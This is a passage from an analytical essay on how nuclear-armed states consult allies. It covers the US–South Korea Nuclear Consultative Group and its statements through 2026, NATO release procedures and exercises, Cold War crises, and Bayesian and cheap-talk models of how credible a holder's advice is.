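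The wording on consultation is no firmer than the "every possible step" that Eisenhower promised Britain in 1953. It also covers only the use of nuclear weapons on the peninsula. If the United States used them elsewhere in Asia, for example in a war over Taiwan, South Korea might face retaliation without having been promised any consultation.

The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea-US Leaders' 'Washington Declaration'* (2023) quotes Yoon as saying that he and Biden had agreed to consult immediately if North Korea attacked with nuclear weapons, but the declaration contains no such unconditional promise. Biden said that he alone had the authority to use American nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *Washington Declaration will help deter NK threat but not 'nuclear sharing' agreement* (2023) reported that when Yoon's deputy national security adviser, Kim Tae-hyo, said that South Koreans would "feel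 that they are sharing nuclear weapons", an American official replied that the United States did not consider this "a de facto nuclear sharing".

Some South Koreans thought their government had conceded too much. The conservative newspaper Chosun Ilbo complained that the declaration had tightened the country's "nuclear shackles". Yoon had talked about building a bomb to get a voice, and then had to promise not to build one. Either side can still back out, his successors by withdrawing that promise or the United States by ending the consultation.

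### How the group works

The NCG first met in Seoul on 18 July 2023. Its work includes how to protect and share information, how the two governments would consult in a nuclear crisis, joint exercises, and what to tell North Korea and the public. A year later the two defense ministries signed guidelines on nuclear deterrence and operations on the peninsula, which Biden and Yoon endorsed on 11 July 2024. The White House's *Joint Statement by President Joseph R. Biden of the United States* (2024), which contains the endorsement, listed the crisis procedures among the work that still needed swift progress.

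Much of the practical work concerns what the allies call conventional-nuclear integration. The United States would carry out any nuclear strike, and South Korean forces would support it with conventional weapons. The allies have practiced the decisions involved in table-top exercises, in which officials and officers talk through an imagined crisis. According to the news agency Yonhap, US Forces Korea recently disclosed that it has a new staff section for this work, J10, which deals with South Korea's Strategic Command.

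South Korean officers who plan this support will probably learn more about American thinking than their predecessors did. They might also gain some leverage from being able to withhold the support, but probably not much, because the United States could launch a nuclear strike without it.

South Korean officials have continued to describe these arrangements in stronger terms than American officials have. According to the Australian news agency AAP, Kim told reporters that the 2024 guidelines meant US nuclear weapons were "specifically being assigned" to missions on the peninsula. The presidents' joint statement does not mention such an assignment.

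### Three statements compared

The group's public statements have changed as new presidents took office in both countries. The White House (2023) account of the first meeting included a warning that a North Korean nuclear attack on the United States or its allies would "result in the end of that regime". It also recorded discussions about "joint planning and execution" of South Korean support for American nuclear operations, and about making American deployments more visible.

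All of this was gone by the fifth meeting, in December 2025, the first of Donald Trump's second term. The Korea Times' *US reaffirms extended deterrence commitment to S. Korea* noted that the meeting's statement, unlike the previous four, did not mention North Korea. The statement also added a South Korean commitment to take the "leading role" in the conventional defense of the peninsula. The newspaper suggested that the warnings may have been dropped to help Trump arrange another summit with Kim Jong Un.

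USFK's *Joint Press Statement on the Sixth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting*, published on 11 June 2026, mentions North Korea again. The two sides confirmed a "shared goal to denuclearize North Korea" and signed rules for protecting the information they exchange. The statement does not repeat the earlier threat to end the regime. *Operationalizing U.S.–ROK Nuclear Cooperation* (Connery, 2026) reports that a leading South Korean newspaper noticed the omission.

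| Subject | July 2023 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Named | Not named | Named |
| Warning that a nuclear attack would end the regime | Included | Dropped | Still absent |
| Goal of denuclearizing North Korea | Not stated | Not stated | Stated |
| "Joint planning and execution" | Included | Dropped | Still absent |
| More visible American deployments | Included | Dropped | Still absent |
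| South Korea's "leading role" in conventional defense | Absent | Added | Not repeated |
| Consultation in a nuclear crisis | Procedures to be developed | Discussed | Reviewed |

All three contain the American commitment to defend South Korea with all US capabilities, including nuclear weapons. South Korea's defense ministry answered worries about the December statement by saying that cooperation was "deepening and taking shape". South Korea may also have wanted some of the changes, since President Lee Jae Myung's government was trying to ease tensions with the North.

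In July 2023 the two governments promised to meet every quarter "at appropriate levels". Senior White House officials led the American side then, but a deputy assistant secretary of defense led it in December 2025 and June 2026. The full group did not meet for nearly a year after January 2025, which made people doubt that Trump would keep it.

### The postponed meeting of 2026

The NCG reports to the Security Consultative Meeting, an annual meeting of the two countries' defense ministers. In November 2025 the ministers praised the group's work and the table-top exercises, according to the U.S. Department of War's *57th Security Consultative Meeting Joint Communique* (2025). They planned to meet again in 2026, but on 28 October they postponed that meeting until early 2027. Bahk (2026) reports in *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027* that South Korea had hoped to use the meeting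 to advance the transfer of wartime operational control, which would put a South Korean general in command of the allies' combined forces in a war.

The meeting has not been pushed into the following year since 1998. South Korea wants the transfer finished before Lee's term ends in 2030, while the United States is wary of a timetable driven by politics. The Korea Times' *Korea seeks 'top-down' approach with US for breakthrough in OPCON transfer* (2026) quotes the defense ministry as denying that the postponement means a delay in the transfer. The nuclear work does not appear to have caused the postponement, but the postponement shows how a dispute over another issue can hold up the ministers' review of that work.

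The NCG scheduled its seventh meeting for 7 and 8 December 2026 in Washington, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on NK nuclear deterrence* (2026). South Koreans were watching for another commitment to denuclearize North Korea. Kim Jong Un had just met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, and their account of the talks did not mention denuclearization. Trump's remarks added to the worry. He called North Korea a "nuclear power" when he took office in January 2025 and said in August 2026 that it had 57 nuclear weapons, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *북핵 묵인론 고조… 핵협의그룹(NCG) '비핵화 명문화' 촉각*.

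### Japan's quieter route

Japan has held regular talks with the United States about extended deterrence since 2010, mostly among officials and with little publicity. In December 2024 the two governments announced guidelines for extended deterrence, which they said reinforce existing procedures for consultation and communication. They did not publish the text.

No Japanese leader had to threaten to build a bomb to start these talks, and South Korea had standing consultations with the United States before Yoon spoke. Both facts count against the idea that only such a threat gets an ally a hearing. A defender of the idea could answer that Japan does not need to make the threat, because American officials already know that it could build weapons if it chose. Japan can enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, and it owns a large stock of plutonium.

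The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026) cites surveys in which about 80 percent of the Japanese public opposed acquiring nuclear weapons. It also reports on a survey of Japanese and South Korean elites, which found that their restraint could quickly weaken if a neighboring country changed its policy. If South Korea built a bomb to gain more influence in Washington, Japan might follow.

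### Has consultation made South Koreans feel safer?

American officials hoped that consultation would reduce South Korean demand for a bomb, and for a few months it may have. The Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea's nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning* reports on a poll on whether South Korea should develop nuclear weapons if North Korea refused to give up its own. Support was 69.6 percent in 2022, fell to 58.5 percent in 2023, after the declaration, and rose to 71.4 percent in 2024.

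The government-funded Korea Institute for National Unification also found a decline. In results released in June 2023, 60 percent of respondents supported a South Korean nuclear arsenal, about ten points fewer than a year and a half earlier. Some of that fall may have come before the declaration, though Perry World House's *Implications of the Washington Declaration and Changes in Indo-Pacific Nuclear Developments* treats the 2023 figures as an improvement that followed it.

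Later polling casts doubt on a lasting effect. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, surveyed 1,000 South Koreans in March 2025 for *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2025* (2025). Support for a national nuclear arsenal reached a record 76.2 percent, up from 70.9 percent the year before. The institute concluded that the declaration and the NCG may have reassured experts and policymakers but had no "discernible effect" on the public.

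These polls cannot show what support would have been without the NCG. Pollsters surveyed the whole country before and after the declaration, with no unaffected group for comparison, and other things changed in the meantime. North Korea and Russia signed a defense pact in 2024, and Trump returned to office two months before Asan's 2025 survey. Pollsters also asked different questions, so the 2023 dip in one series is not directly comparable with the 2025 record in another.

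The initial level of public confidence is clearer. When the Asan Institute asked whether the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea even at the risk of its own security, 43.1 percent of respondents said yes in 2022 and 45.6 percent in March 2023, just before the declaration. A consultative group can give South Korean officials more information about American plans, but it does not make American cities less vulnerable.

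### Has the United States acted differently?

An ally's sense of security and the holder's behavior can change independently. Hynd and Broad found that by early 2025 the United States and South Korea had largely carried out their promises on consultation, deployments and exercises, but that this had done little to change South Korean views of the American guarantee. They blame poorly defined and poorly explained commitments, what the agreement contained, and how easily it could lapse.

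South Korea's talk of a bomb probably changed American behavior. Within months of a public threat, the Biden administration created a new body, sent a submarine and worked with South Korean officials on crisis procedures, which is more than South Korea got in the 1970s. None of this shows that a president would decide differently about using nuclear weapons, and Biden said the decision remained his.

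### What a bomb would cost

South Korea would have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it could lawfully build nuclear weapons. The treaty allows a member to withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and South Korea could point to North Korea's arsenal. Other governments would not have to accept that argument or keep trading with South Korea.

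South Korea's economy is vulnerable to sanctions. Connery notes that the country imports about 94 percent of its energy and does not enrich uranium, although it runs a large fleet of reactors. Foreign suppliers could cut off the reactors' fuel. South Koreans seem to take this threat seriously when pollsters mention it. In the 2023 unification institute survey, support for nuclear weapons fell from 60 percent to 36 or 37 percent if sanctions would follow, according to The Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament*. The political scientists Sangyong Son and Jong Hee Park call this the "enlightening effect" of information about sanctions.

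A South Korean program could also make war more likely before it made the country safer. Perry World House's *Breaking Bad* warns that North Korea might be tempted to strike first, and that Russia, China and Japan would all see a new threat. De Gaulle faced a similar period of weakness in the early 1960s, but American troops stood between France and the Soviet army, and the United States did not threaten to abandon France.

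South Korea was less successful the first time it tried. President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons program in the 1970s, after the United States started withdrawing troops. American officials pressed him to stop, warning that he was risking both the alliance and civil nuclear cooperation. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and dropped its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant early the next year.

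### What a threat can achieve

A government might avoid most of these drawbacks by acquiring only the option to build weapons. South Korea has moved slightly in that direction, with American help. In October 2025 Trump endorsed nuclear-powered submarines for South Korea and supported its civil enrichment and reprocessing, subject to American law and the existing nuclear agreement. South Korea announced its submarine program in May 2026 and plans to use low-enriched uranium. A proposed law would forbid using the fuel for weapons. Connery thinks South Korea must pursue this independence without appearing to seek a weapons option "under another name".

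A country may gain more influence by quietly keeping the option to build a bomb than by openly threatening to build one. If South Korea makes that threat and does not follow through, American officials may take its next threat less seriously. North Korea may also take the threat as a sign that South Korea does not trust the United States to protect it. Dodge (2024) writes in *Trends in Allied Assurance*, which draws on interviews with more than a dozen experts, mostly from allied countries, that some allies avoid questioning American credibility in public for this reason. These allies also see no practical alternative to American protection for now.

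The threat works only while the United States wants to prevent a South Korean bomb. *The United States–Republic of Korea Alliance* (Cha and Choi) lists preventing one as one of the two central aims of the American guarantee, along with deterring North Korea. But some American experts already argue that South Korea should have its own nuclear weapons. *The Commitment Costs of Extended Deterrence and US Public Support* (Kim and Huffmon, 2025) reports two survey experiments with South Carolina voters. The results supported the prediction that people in the protecting country favor gradually withdrawing the guarantee when it is costly and the ally has no nuclear deterrent of its own. Voters in one state do not make American policy, but a president who saw a South Korean bomb as a way to spend less on defending South Korea would have no reason to offer consultation to prevent one.

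## Whether there is time to consult in a crisis

The value of American promises to consult South Korea and the NATO allies depends partly on how long consultation takes and how long a crisis lasts. Defenders of the holder's freedom to decide expect a crisis to be too short for consultation. Many supporters of early consultation agree, which is why they want allies to settle their disagreements in peacetime. An ally that relies on refusing the use of its bases needs enough warning to refuse. A Gaullist would answer that a country with its own weapons doesn't have to wait for anyone.

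### How a request would have traveled

By the mid-1970s NATO had a fairly settled routine for deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. If Soviet forces broke through in West Germany and the troops facing them could not hold, a commander at the front would ask to use a few nuclear weapons, and the request would go up to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR).

*No Annihilation Without Representation* recounts how General Bernard Rogers, who then held that post, described the next steps to the US Senate in 1982. He would first send an "early notification" to get political leaders thinking about giving permission. Then he would send a warning, which officers called a Whiskey message, that a request was coming. The request, a Romeo message, would go simultaneously to NATO headquarters, every member's defense minister, and the United States and Britain as the nuclear powers. The warning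 gave governments a head start, because requests took a long time to arrive and ministers needed time to discuss them.

In Brussels, the ambassadors on the Defence Planning Committee would discuss the request while their governments sent them instructions. Senior officers on NATO's Military Committee could advise them, but only by presenting their own countries' positions. The Secretary General would pass the ambassadors' views to the nuclear powers. Meanwhile, the British prime minister would be talking directly to the American president and the West German chancellor.

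The country that owned the weapons would then decide, and tell the commander, the other governments and the Council. If it agreed, the crews would still need the codes that unlocked the warheads. NATO officials said the codes would arrive at the last minute, with the order to fire. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Facing Up to First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1986), Daniel Charles cites Paul Bracken, a Yale scholar who suspected that this plan would fail under the pressure of a war.

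The president could also skip the procedure. SACEUR commanded the American forces in Europe as well as NATO's, and according to a 1973 report to the Senate, the president could "unilaterally direct" him in his American role to use nuclear weapons.

### Minutes, hours or days

A Soviet missile attack on the United States would have left the least time to consult. At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles. The aide called again and raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from phoning Carter when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems had not reported any launches. The false alarm came from exercise tapes that someone had put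 into the computer. Nate Jones (2013) takes this account in *The 1983 War Scare* from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who had worked for Brzezinski.

Nobody could consult more than a dozen governments in seven minutes. But seven minutes also leaves very little time to discover a mistake, and Brzezinski had already concluded that the United States must hit back.

In Europe there might have been slightly more time. The CIA (1985) estimated that NATO would have two or three hours' warning of a nuclear strike at best, if the Soviet Union and its allies had made most of their preparations before the war began. According to Charles, American units had to be able to get their warheads out of storage within two hours. Allied governments would have been giving their views while crews were moving the weapons.

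NATO was more likely, however, to have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first. In the scenario that most analysts accepted, the alliance would do so while losing a conventional war, to persuade the Soviet Union to stop. Governments would probably have watched that defeat develop over days. Lack of time is therefore a strong argument against consulting before retaliation, but a much weaker one against consulting before first use, the decision that mattered most to a country like West Germany.

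NATO's exercise Able Archer 83 gives a rough idea of the timetable planners had in mind. In the script, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe asked for a second round of nuclear strikes late on 9 November 1983. The players standing in for political leaders approved the request the following afternoon, and the simulated strikes followed on the morning of 11 November. A day and a half would be long enough to hear from every ally if communications worked and ministers were available.

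Charles argued that whether there is time to consult is always a subjective judgment, because it depends on how acceptable the alternatives seem. A president who thinks an army will collapse by evening will think there is less time than an ally who thinks it can hold until morning.

### What the exercises left out

The exercises give reason to doubt that communications would have worked or that ministers would have been available. At the Fallex 66 exercise, four years after the Athens Guidelines, somebody asked SACEUR, General Lyman Lemnitzer, what he did with requests for limited nuclear use. He said he put them on the Secretary General's desk and the Secretary General took them from there. At Fallex 68, where staff officers practiced making their requests persuasive, the allies had still not settled the Military Committee's role.

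The allies tested the consultation procedure more thoroughly in WINTEX-75. The commanders in Europe and the Atlantic sent the Defence Planning Committee a handful of warnings and requests, and a mock Cabinet in London considered them and instructed the British ambassador. American officials worried about how long the messages took to reach Brussels and the capitals. The West German ambassador doubted that the exercise was of much use, because his government had sent senior people to take part and the others had not.

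After WINTEX-77, an American assessment criticized players for skipping the "weighty decisions involved in getting 15 nations simultaneously to go to war". Charles adds that participants in these exercises hardly discussed when to move warheads out of storage, although governments would have faced that decision before any request to fire.

No political leaders took part in Able Archer 83, a purely military exercise meant to ensure that forces could carry out a nuclear order. That was reasonable to practice, but officers who play prime ministers can approve a strike on schedule without facing a divided cabinet or frightened voters. Michaels notes that in nearly all these exercises, the people playing the political authorities were military personnel or officials who would not have made the decision in a real crisis.

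These exercises therefore probably made consultation look quicker than it would have been. American officials could take the slowness of real consultation as support for keeping the procedure loose. But governments could have fixed some of the problems by improving communications and sending their ministers to the exercises.

### Cuba, October 1962

On the morning of 16 October 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He and a small group of advisers spent six days debating in secret what to do. On the evening of 22 October, he went on television and announced a naval blockade of the island.

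Britain heard before most other allies. On 21 October Kennedy told the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, about the missiles and asked whether he favored an air strike or a blockade. Ormsby-Gore favored the blockade, which Kennedy had already chosen. A message reached Macmillan that night. France, West Germany and the rest of NATO learned of the plan on the day of the broadcast.

Canada shared the air defense of North America with the United States, but Prime Minister John Diefenbaker received his briefing only about two hours before Kennedy spoke. The Americans wanted Canada to raise the alert level of its air defenses to match their own. Diefenbaker withheld approval until 24 October, although his defense minister, Douglas Harkness, had quietly told the forces to get ready. The lack of consultation may have made Canada less cooperative in a crisis in which the United States wanted to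 move quickly.

Six days was long enough for Kennedy to ask a few heads of government for their views. He chose not to because a leak could have let the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, act first. That was a serious reason for secrecy, but it doesn't show that he lacked time. He trusted Macmillan with the news a day early and could have done so sooner.

Kennedy consulted Britain more once the blockade was public. He telephoned Macmillan often, and Ormsby-Gore suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev longer to think. Kennedy liked the idea, though it is unclear whether the navy moved its line. Britain had almost no part in choosing the policy but could comment on how Kennedy carried it out.

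### The alert of October 1973

Eleven years later the United States had much less time. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and by 24 October Israeli forces had surrounded an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire. That evening the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed sending American and Soviet troops to Egypt together, and warned that he might otherwise have to consider acting alone. His message reached Kissinger at around ten o'clock. Before midnight, Kissinger and a few other senior officials, meeting without Nixon, had put American forces around the world on higher alert, including those based in allied countries.

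Kissinger telephoned the British ambassador, Lord Cromer, at about one in the morning, after the order had gone out. Most other allies found out hours later, some of them from the news.

Time was short, but Kissinger could have called Cromer before giving the order. American officials also had reason to expect objections, because most European allies had refused to help with an American airlift of weapons to Israel. The allies had no formal right to complain, since the American promises covered the use of nuclear weapons and not alerts, even though an alert could make their territory a target.

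### When the enemy is watching

Consultation can also be dangerous if an enemy notices it. The KGB's February 1983 instructions to watch for NATO's nuclear consultations are imperfect evidence of this. Nate Jones points out that only the first page survives in facsimile. The rest is an English translation with no Russian text to check it against.

But a document from East German files supports them. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists the activation of NATO's "nuclear consultations" as a sign that an attack was imminent. Soviet and East German spies were also to look for Whiskey messages, unplanned visits to Washington by allied politicians, and unusually intensive exchanges between allied governments. If NATO had kept its promise to consult early in a crisis, it would have produced many of these signs.

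On 5 November 1983, KGB headquarters told its London station that only seven to ten days might pass between a preliminary Western decision to attack and the order to fire. NATO's exercise Able Archer 83 began two days later. According to a British report of March 1984, published by the National Security Archive, NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war, which made the exercise of considerable interest to the Soviet Union. Later in November, the Soviet defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that it was becoming hard to tell NATO's exercises from a real attack, according to the National Security Archive (2018).

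Historians and former officials disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. Gates thought the leaders believed the situation was very dangerous, even if they did not expect an attack that November. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the CIA's first analysis of the episode, thought they were "rattling their pots and pans". Jones concludes that they were both afraid and exploiting the fear for propaganda.

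If Soviet leaders had believed that NATO was about to fire, they might have tried to fire first. A Soviet general, Valentin Varennikov, recalled that his forces practiced a preemptive strike in a 1983 exercise. But in 1985 the CIA doubted that Soviet forces in Europe could predict a NATO nuclear attack confidently enough to preempt it if they relied only on the reconnaissance systems available to them.

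Deciding alone would not have kept a president's intentions secret either. The KGB's list also includes full parking lots at the White House, officials leaving dinners early, and crews taking nuclear weapons out of storage. Charles cites the Soviet specialist Stephen Meyer, who thought moving the warheads might be the main sign Soviet commanders looked for. Most of these signs would still have appeared if the president had consulted no allies, because the preparations behind them would still have been necessary.

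### Agreeing in advance

Dulles's idea of agreeing beforehand on what to do in particular circumstances could address the shortage of time. Canada's 1965 procedures came close to this. Canada gave up its say in the emergencies listed in the procedures, but it had time to negotiate which ones to include.

Such an agreement works best when everyone can recognize the event it covers. Soviet bombers crossing the Arctic would have been hard to mistake, but the Canadian procedures also covered an attack on another NATO ally, which would have been less clear. By the late 1950s NATO planners were worrying about "infiltrations, incursions or hostile local actions" as well as a full invasion. The officer with authority to fire would have had to decide whether a border raid in Turkey, for example, counted as an attack on an ally.

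Other crises may not fit the agreed categories. The Athens Guidelines, which sorted possible wars by how the Soviet Union might attack NATO, were five months old when Kennedy learned about the missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union had not attacked anyone, and Kennedy's first decision was about a blockade. The guidelines were no more help in October 1973, when the danger came from a war in the Middle East.

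NATO never agreed on precise criteria for using nuclear weapons, despite years of trying. According to the Federation of American Scientists, ministers agreed in general terms that a first strike should send the enemy an unmistakable political signal, keep the risk of escalation under control, and harm civilians as little as possible. Governments could use these aims to debate a request to use the weapons, but two allies could accept all of them and still disagree about whether to fire.

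Even narrower commitments met resistance. In the spring of 1983, General Rogers reportedly asked defense ministers to approve standing plans for moving warheads out of storage early in a crisis. Some objected strongly, and NATO dropped the idea. Rogers had good military reasons, since warheads in storage were easy targets, but the Soviet Union might have taken their removal as preparation for an attack. Charles thought ministers should discuss the question thoroughly in peacetime. He did not want them to set conditions that would make the move automatic, because they would then lose control of a decision that could itself widen the war.

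His suggestion would save time, because ministers would already know the arguments, but it would not assure an ally about the outcome. A list of agreed responses would also be hard to write today. Majnemer doubts that NATO governments would all approve nuclear retaliation even after a Russian nuclear strike, particularly if the strike was limited or Russia was losing the war. They might disagree about whether a nuclear response was morally acceptable or would do more good than a conventional one.

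### Decisions that were not urgent

Holders have also failed to consult when they had months to do so. On 27 October 1962, President Kennedy's brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within a few months. Time was short that day because a Soviet missile had shot down an American aircraft over Cuba and the president's advisers feared war. But the missiles stayed in Turkey until the following April. Before then, American officials persuaded the Turkish government to give them up in exchange for cover from Polaris submarines, without telling it that Kennedy had already promised the Soviet Union he would remove them. The United States kept the bargain secret for about a quarter of a century.

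The US-Soviet agreement on preventing nuclear war took even longer. Soviet leaders proposed it in the spring of 1972, and the two countries signed it in June 1973. The Americans therefore had more than a year to show all their allies the text, as they did Britain, but chose not to. Some allies concluded that the United States now put consultation with the Soviet Union ahead of consultation with them. American officials answered that nothing in the agreement required secrecy, and promised to "remain in the closest contact" with their allies during any talks with the Soviet Union, a reassurance they could have offered before signing.

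Allies may still disagree even when they have plenty of time, though. In May 1974 the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) began studying what NATO should tell an enemy, other countries and the public about its intention to use nuclear weapons. A warning sent before NATO had decided would amount to an ultimatum. One sent after the decision but before the strike might keep the enemy from mistaking a limited attack for a larger one, but it might also prompt the enemy to strike first. A public message could show that NATO was acting only as a last resort, whereas a secret one would make it easier for Soviet leaders to back down without losing face. The United States insisted that the nuclear power make the final decision on any warning. A Canadian diplomat wanted to know how this fitted with the American promise to consult the Soviet Union.

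When the allies reviewed their exercise in March 1983, almost nine years after the study began, they still had no formal procedure for sending the message.

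## Whether a party without access can judge the decision

If a NATO commander had asked to use nuclear weapons in the mid-1970s, the ambassadors in Brussels would have learned about the battle mainly from his request. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, the allies had reaffirmed by 1974 that "primary responsibility" for military advice on nuclear use lay with the major NATO commanders, so the officers making the request would also have been the main advisers on whether to approve it.

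More time would not have solved this, because an ally that knows only what the holder tells it has trouble judging whether the holder is right. The holder also has little reason to change its mind for someone who knows less.

### How good an adviser has to be

Suppose a president is 70 percent sure that a nuclear strike is the right choice, and will order it if he is more than 50 percent sure. He asks an ally, who objects. The objection should lower his confidence more if the ally is more often right about such questions.

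In 100 situations like this one, the strike is right in 70 and wrong in 30. An ally who is right 80 percent of the time wrongly objects in 14 of the 70 and rightly objects in 24 of the 30. When the ally objects, then, the strike is right in only 14 of 38 cases, or about 37 percent, and the president should call it off.

An ally who is right 60 percent of the time would object wrongly in 28 situations and rightly in 18. The strike is then right in 28 cases out of 46, or about 61 percent, and the president goes ahead. If q is the ally's accuracy, his confidence after an objection is

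0.7(1 − q) / [0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q]

This equals one half when q is 0.7, so the ally has to be right more than 70 percent of the time before its objection changes anything. If the president starts out 90 percent sure, the ally has to be right more than 90 percent of the time. The requirement is much lower if the president is still only 55 percent sure. This is another reason for allies to speak early, and a drawback of the arrangements Melvin Laird preferred in 1969, which let the United States decide tentatively before consulting anyone.

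The calculation assumes that the president knows how accurate the ally is, that he revises his belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for taking new evidence into account, and that the ally is equally accurate whether the strike is right or wrong. The 50 percent threshold treats a mistaken nuclear strike and a mistaken failure to strike as equally bad. If the president thought a mistaken strike was worse and so needed to be 65 percent sure, an objection from the less accurate ally would stop him too.

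The most doubtful assumption is that the ally's mistakes are independent of the president's. If three allies who were each right 60 percent of the time all objected independently, their objections would lower his confidence to about 41 percent. But if all three relied on the same American briefing, their objections might lower it little more than a single objection would.

The president and the ally must also mean the same thing by "right". An ally that expects to lose its cities in Soviet retaliation may object to a strike that would serve American interests well. A president might still listen, because he can learn from the objection what the ally stands to lose and whether it might close its bases. The ally can be the best authority on both, even if it is a poor judge of a battle.

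### What a holder can credibly say

The ally's accuracy depends partly on what the holder tells it, and the two may want different things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this kind of exchange. A sender who knows something that a receiver does not makes a report, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The receiver cannot check the report, and making it has no direct effect on the sender.

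In an alliance, the holder might know how serious a threat is, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the ally considers every level equally likely. The ally hears the holder's report and chooses how much support to give, on the same scale. The ally wants its support to match the threat, but the holder wants somewhat more, by a fixed amount b, called its bias. If the threat is 0.5 and the bias is 0.1, the ally wants to give 0.5 and the holder wants to get 0.6. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the support it wanted and the support the ally gives.

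The holder cannot credibly report an exact number. If the ally believed such reports, a holder facing a threat of 0.5 would report 0.6. The ally would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the holder would exaggerate more. A vaguer report can be credible, because the holder can then exaggerate only by a large step, which may get it more support than it wants.

Suppose the holder says only whether the threat is above or below some cut-off, c. If the ally hears "below", its best response is the middle of the lower range, c/2. If it hears "above", it gives the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. The holder will report honestly only if it is indifferent between these two responses when the threat is exactly at the cut-off. The support it wants at that point is c + b, which must therefore lie halfway between them:

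c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

Solving this gives c = ½ − 2b. With a bias of 0.1 the cut-off is 0.3, so the holder can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the ally responds with 0.15 or 0.65 respectively. A holder facing a threat of exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. The holder prefers the smaller response if the threat is lower and the larger response if it is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

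As the bias grows, the cut-off falls. When the bias reaches 1/4, the cut-off is zero and the holder can convey nothing. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) also derives this limit. The holder can be more precise when interests are closer. According to *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), a bias from 1/12 up to 1/4 allows at most two distinct messages, and a bias from 1/24 up to 1/12 allows three.

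With a bias of 0.1, "above 0.3" covers 70 percent of the scale, so the ally learns rather little from a warning. It learns more from reassurance, because a holder that wants extra support gains nothing by playing down the threat. The reverse holds for an AI developer that wants a government to be less worried than it would be if it knew the facts. If the developer's bias is 0.1 in that direction, the cut-off moves to 0.7, and "below 0.7" becomes the vague message.

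The holder loses from this too. At a bias of 0.1, its average loss is about 0.041 when it can send only two messages, but would be 0.01 if the ally could believe exact reports. So even a holder tempted to exaggerate may benefit from letting others check what it says. *On the Price of Transparency* finds that in this game, a sender who could openly commit to a reporting rule beforehand would choose to tell the truth.

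Real allies may do better than the model predicts because they deal with each other for decades. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies a repeated version of the game, in which the prospect of future dealings can sustain honesty that would be impossible in a single conversation. A holder that exaggerates in one crisis may get less support in the next. But a government that believes it is about to lose a war may care little about its reputation afterward.

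People in laboratory experiments are also more honest than the theory predicts. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, the economists Cai and Wang found that senders revealed less as their interests diverged from the receivers', but consistently more than they would have if they had cared only about their payoffs. This may not hold for people defending a war plan, who have more at stake than the subjects did.

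The number of allies listening may also matter. A survey by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, describes a model by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which a sender can sometimes be honest with two receivers together but with neither of them alone, because the temptation to mislead one offsets the temptation to mislead the other. But in an example from *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games*, a witness to the conversation increases the sender's effective bias, which can leave the sender with fewer credible messages.

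### Requests written to persuade

NATO's Fallex 68 exercise provides some evidence of exaggeration in practice. Carne (1968) observed the exercise and described it in *SACEUR's Selective Release Procedures and Nuclear Policy Decisions*, a working paper for RAND, an American research organization. He thought NATO had adapted its procedure for requesting nuclear weapons from the one armies use to request artillery and air support.

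That procedure works reasonably well for artillery, because the officer who decides is close to the battle and has limited resources to share out. A nuclear request also started with a local commander who felt he could no longer cope, but it had to pass through one headquarters after another to reach national leaders. Each headquarters considered whether the justification was "adequate", which Carne took to mean that the situation was hopeless. Senior commanders concentrated on whether the local commander was as hard-pressed as he claimed and whether his plan was the best way to contain the threat. National leaders had to decide the much larger question of whether to start using nuclear weapons at all.

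Carne called the result "nuclear-request gamesmanship" and noted that NATO had put much effort into training staffs to write "good" requests. Michaels, who cites Carne's paper, writes that staff officers tried to make the situation appear desperate enough to win approval.

This resembles the exaggeration in Sobel and Crawford's model, and the senior commanders' suspicion also fits the model. But the officers who wrote the requests were not the holder. The American president would have received the same request as the allies, and it could have misled him too. An ally might then have told him something useful. West Germany, for example, had its own troops in the field and could have compared a request with their commanders' reports.

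Carne wanted NATO to stop relying on requests. Instead, commanders at the front would report what was happening and what alternatives they saw. Higher headquarters would add a broader view and more options, and the most senior commanders would give political leaders an objective appraisal rather than "a powerful advocacy" of nuclear use. This would have helped the allies as much as the president. NATO was still using requests in 1982.

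Carne's paper is one analyst's view of one exercise, and the version declassified in 2016 is missing passages. The paper is good evidence that staff officers learned to write persuasively, but it cannot show how much they would have exaggerated in a war, when soldiers' lives would have depended on the answer.

### What secrecy rules keep back

A holder that wants to be open with an ally may be legally barred from sharing some information. The US Atomic Energy Act, for example, treats whole subjects as secret, including nuclear weapon design and the production of material for weapons. Since 1954 it has allowed the United States to share some of this information with allies for defense planning and training, including the weapons' power and effects, but it restricts design information much more tightly.

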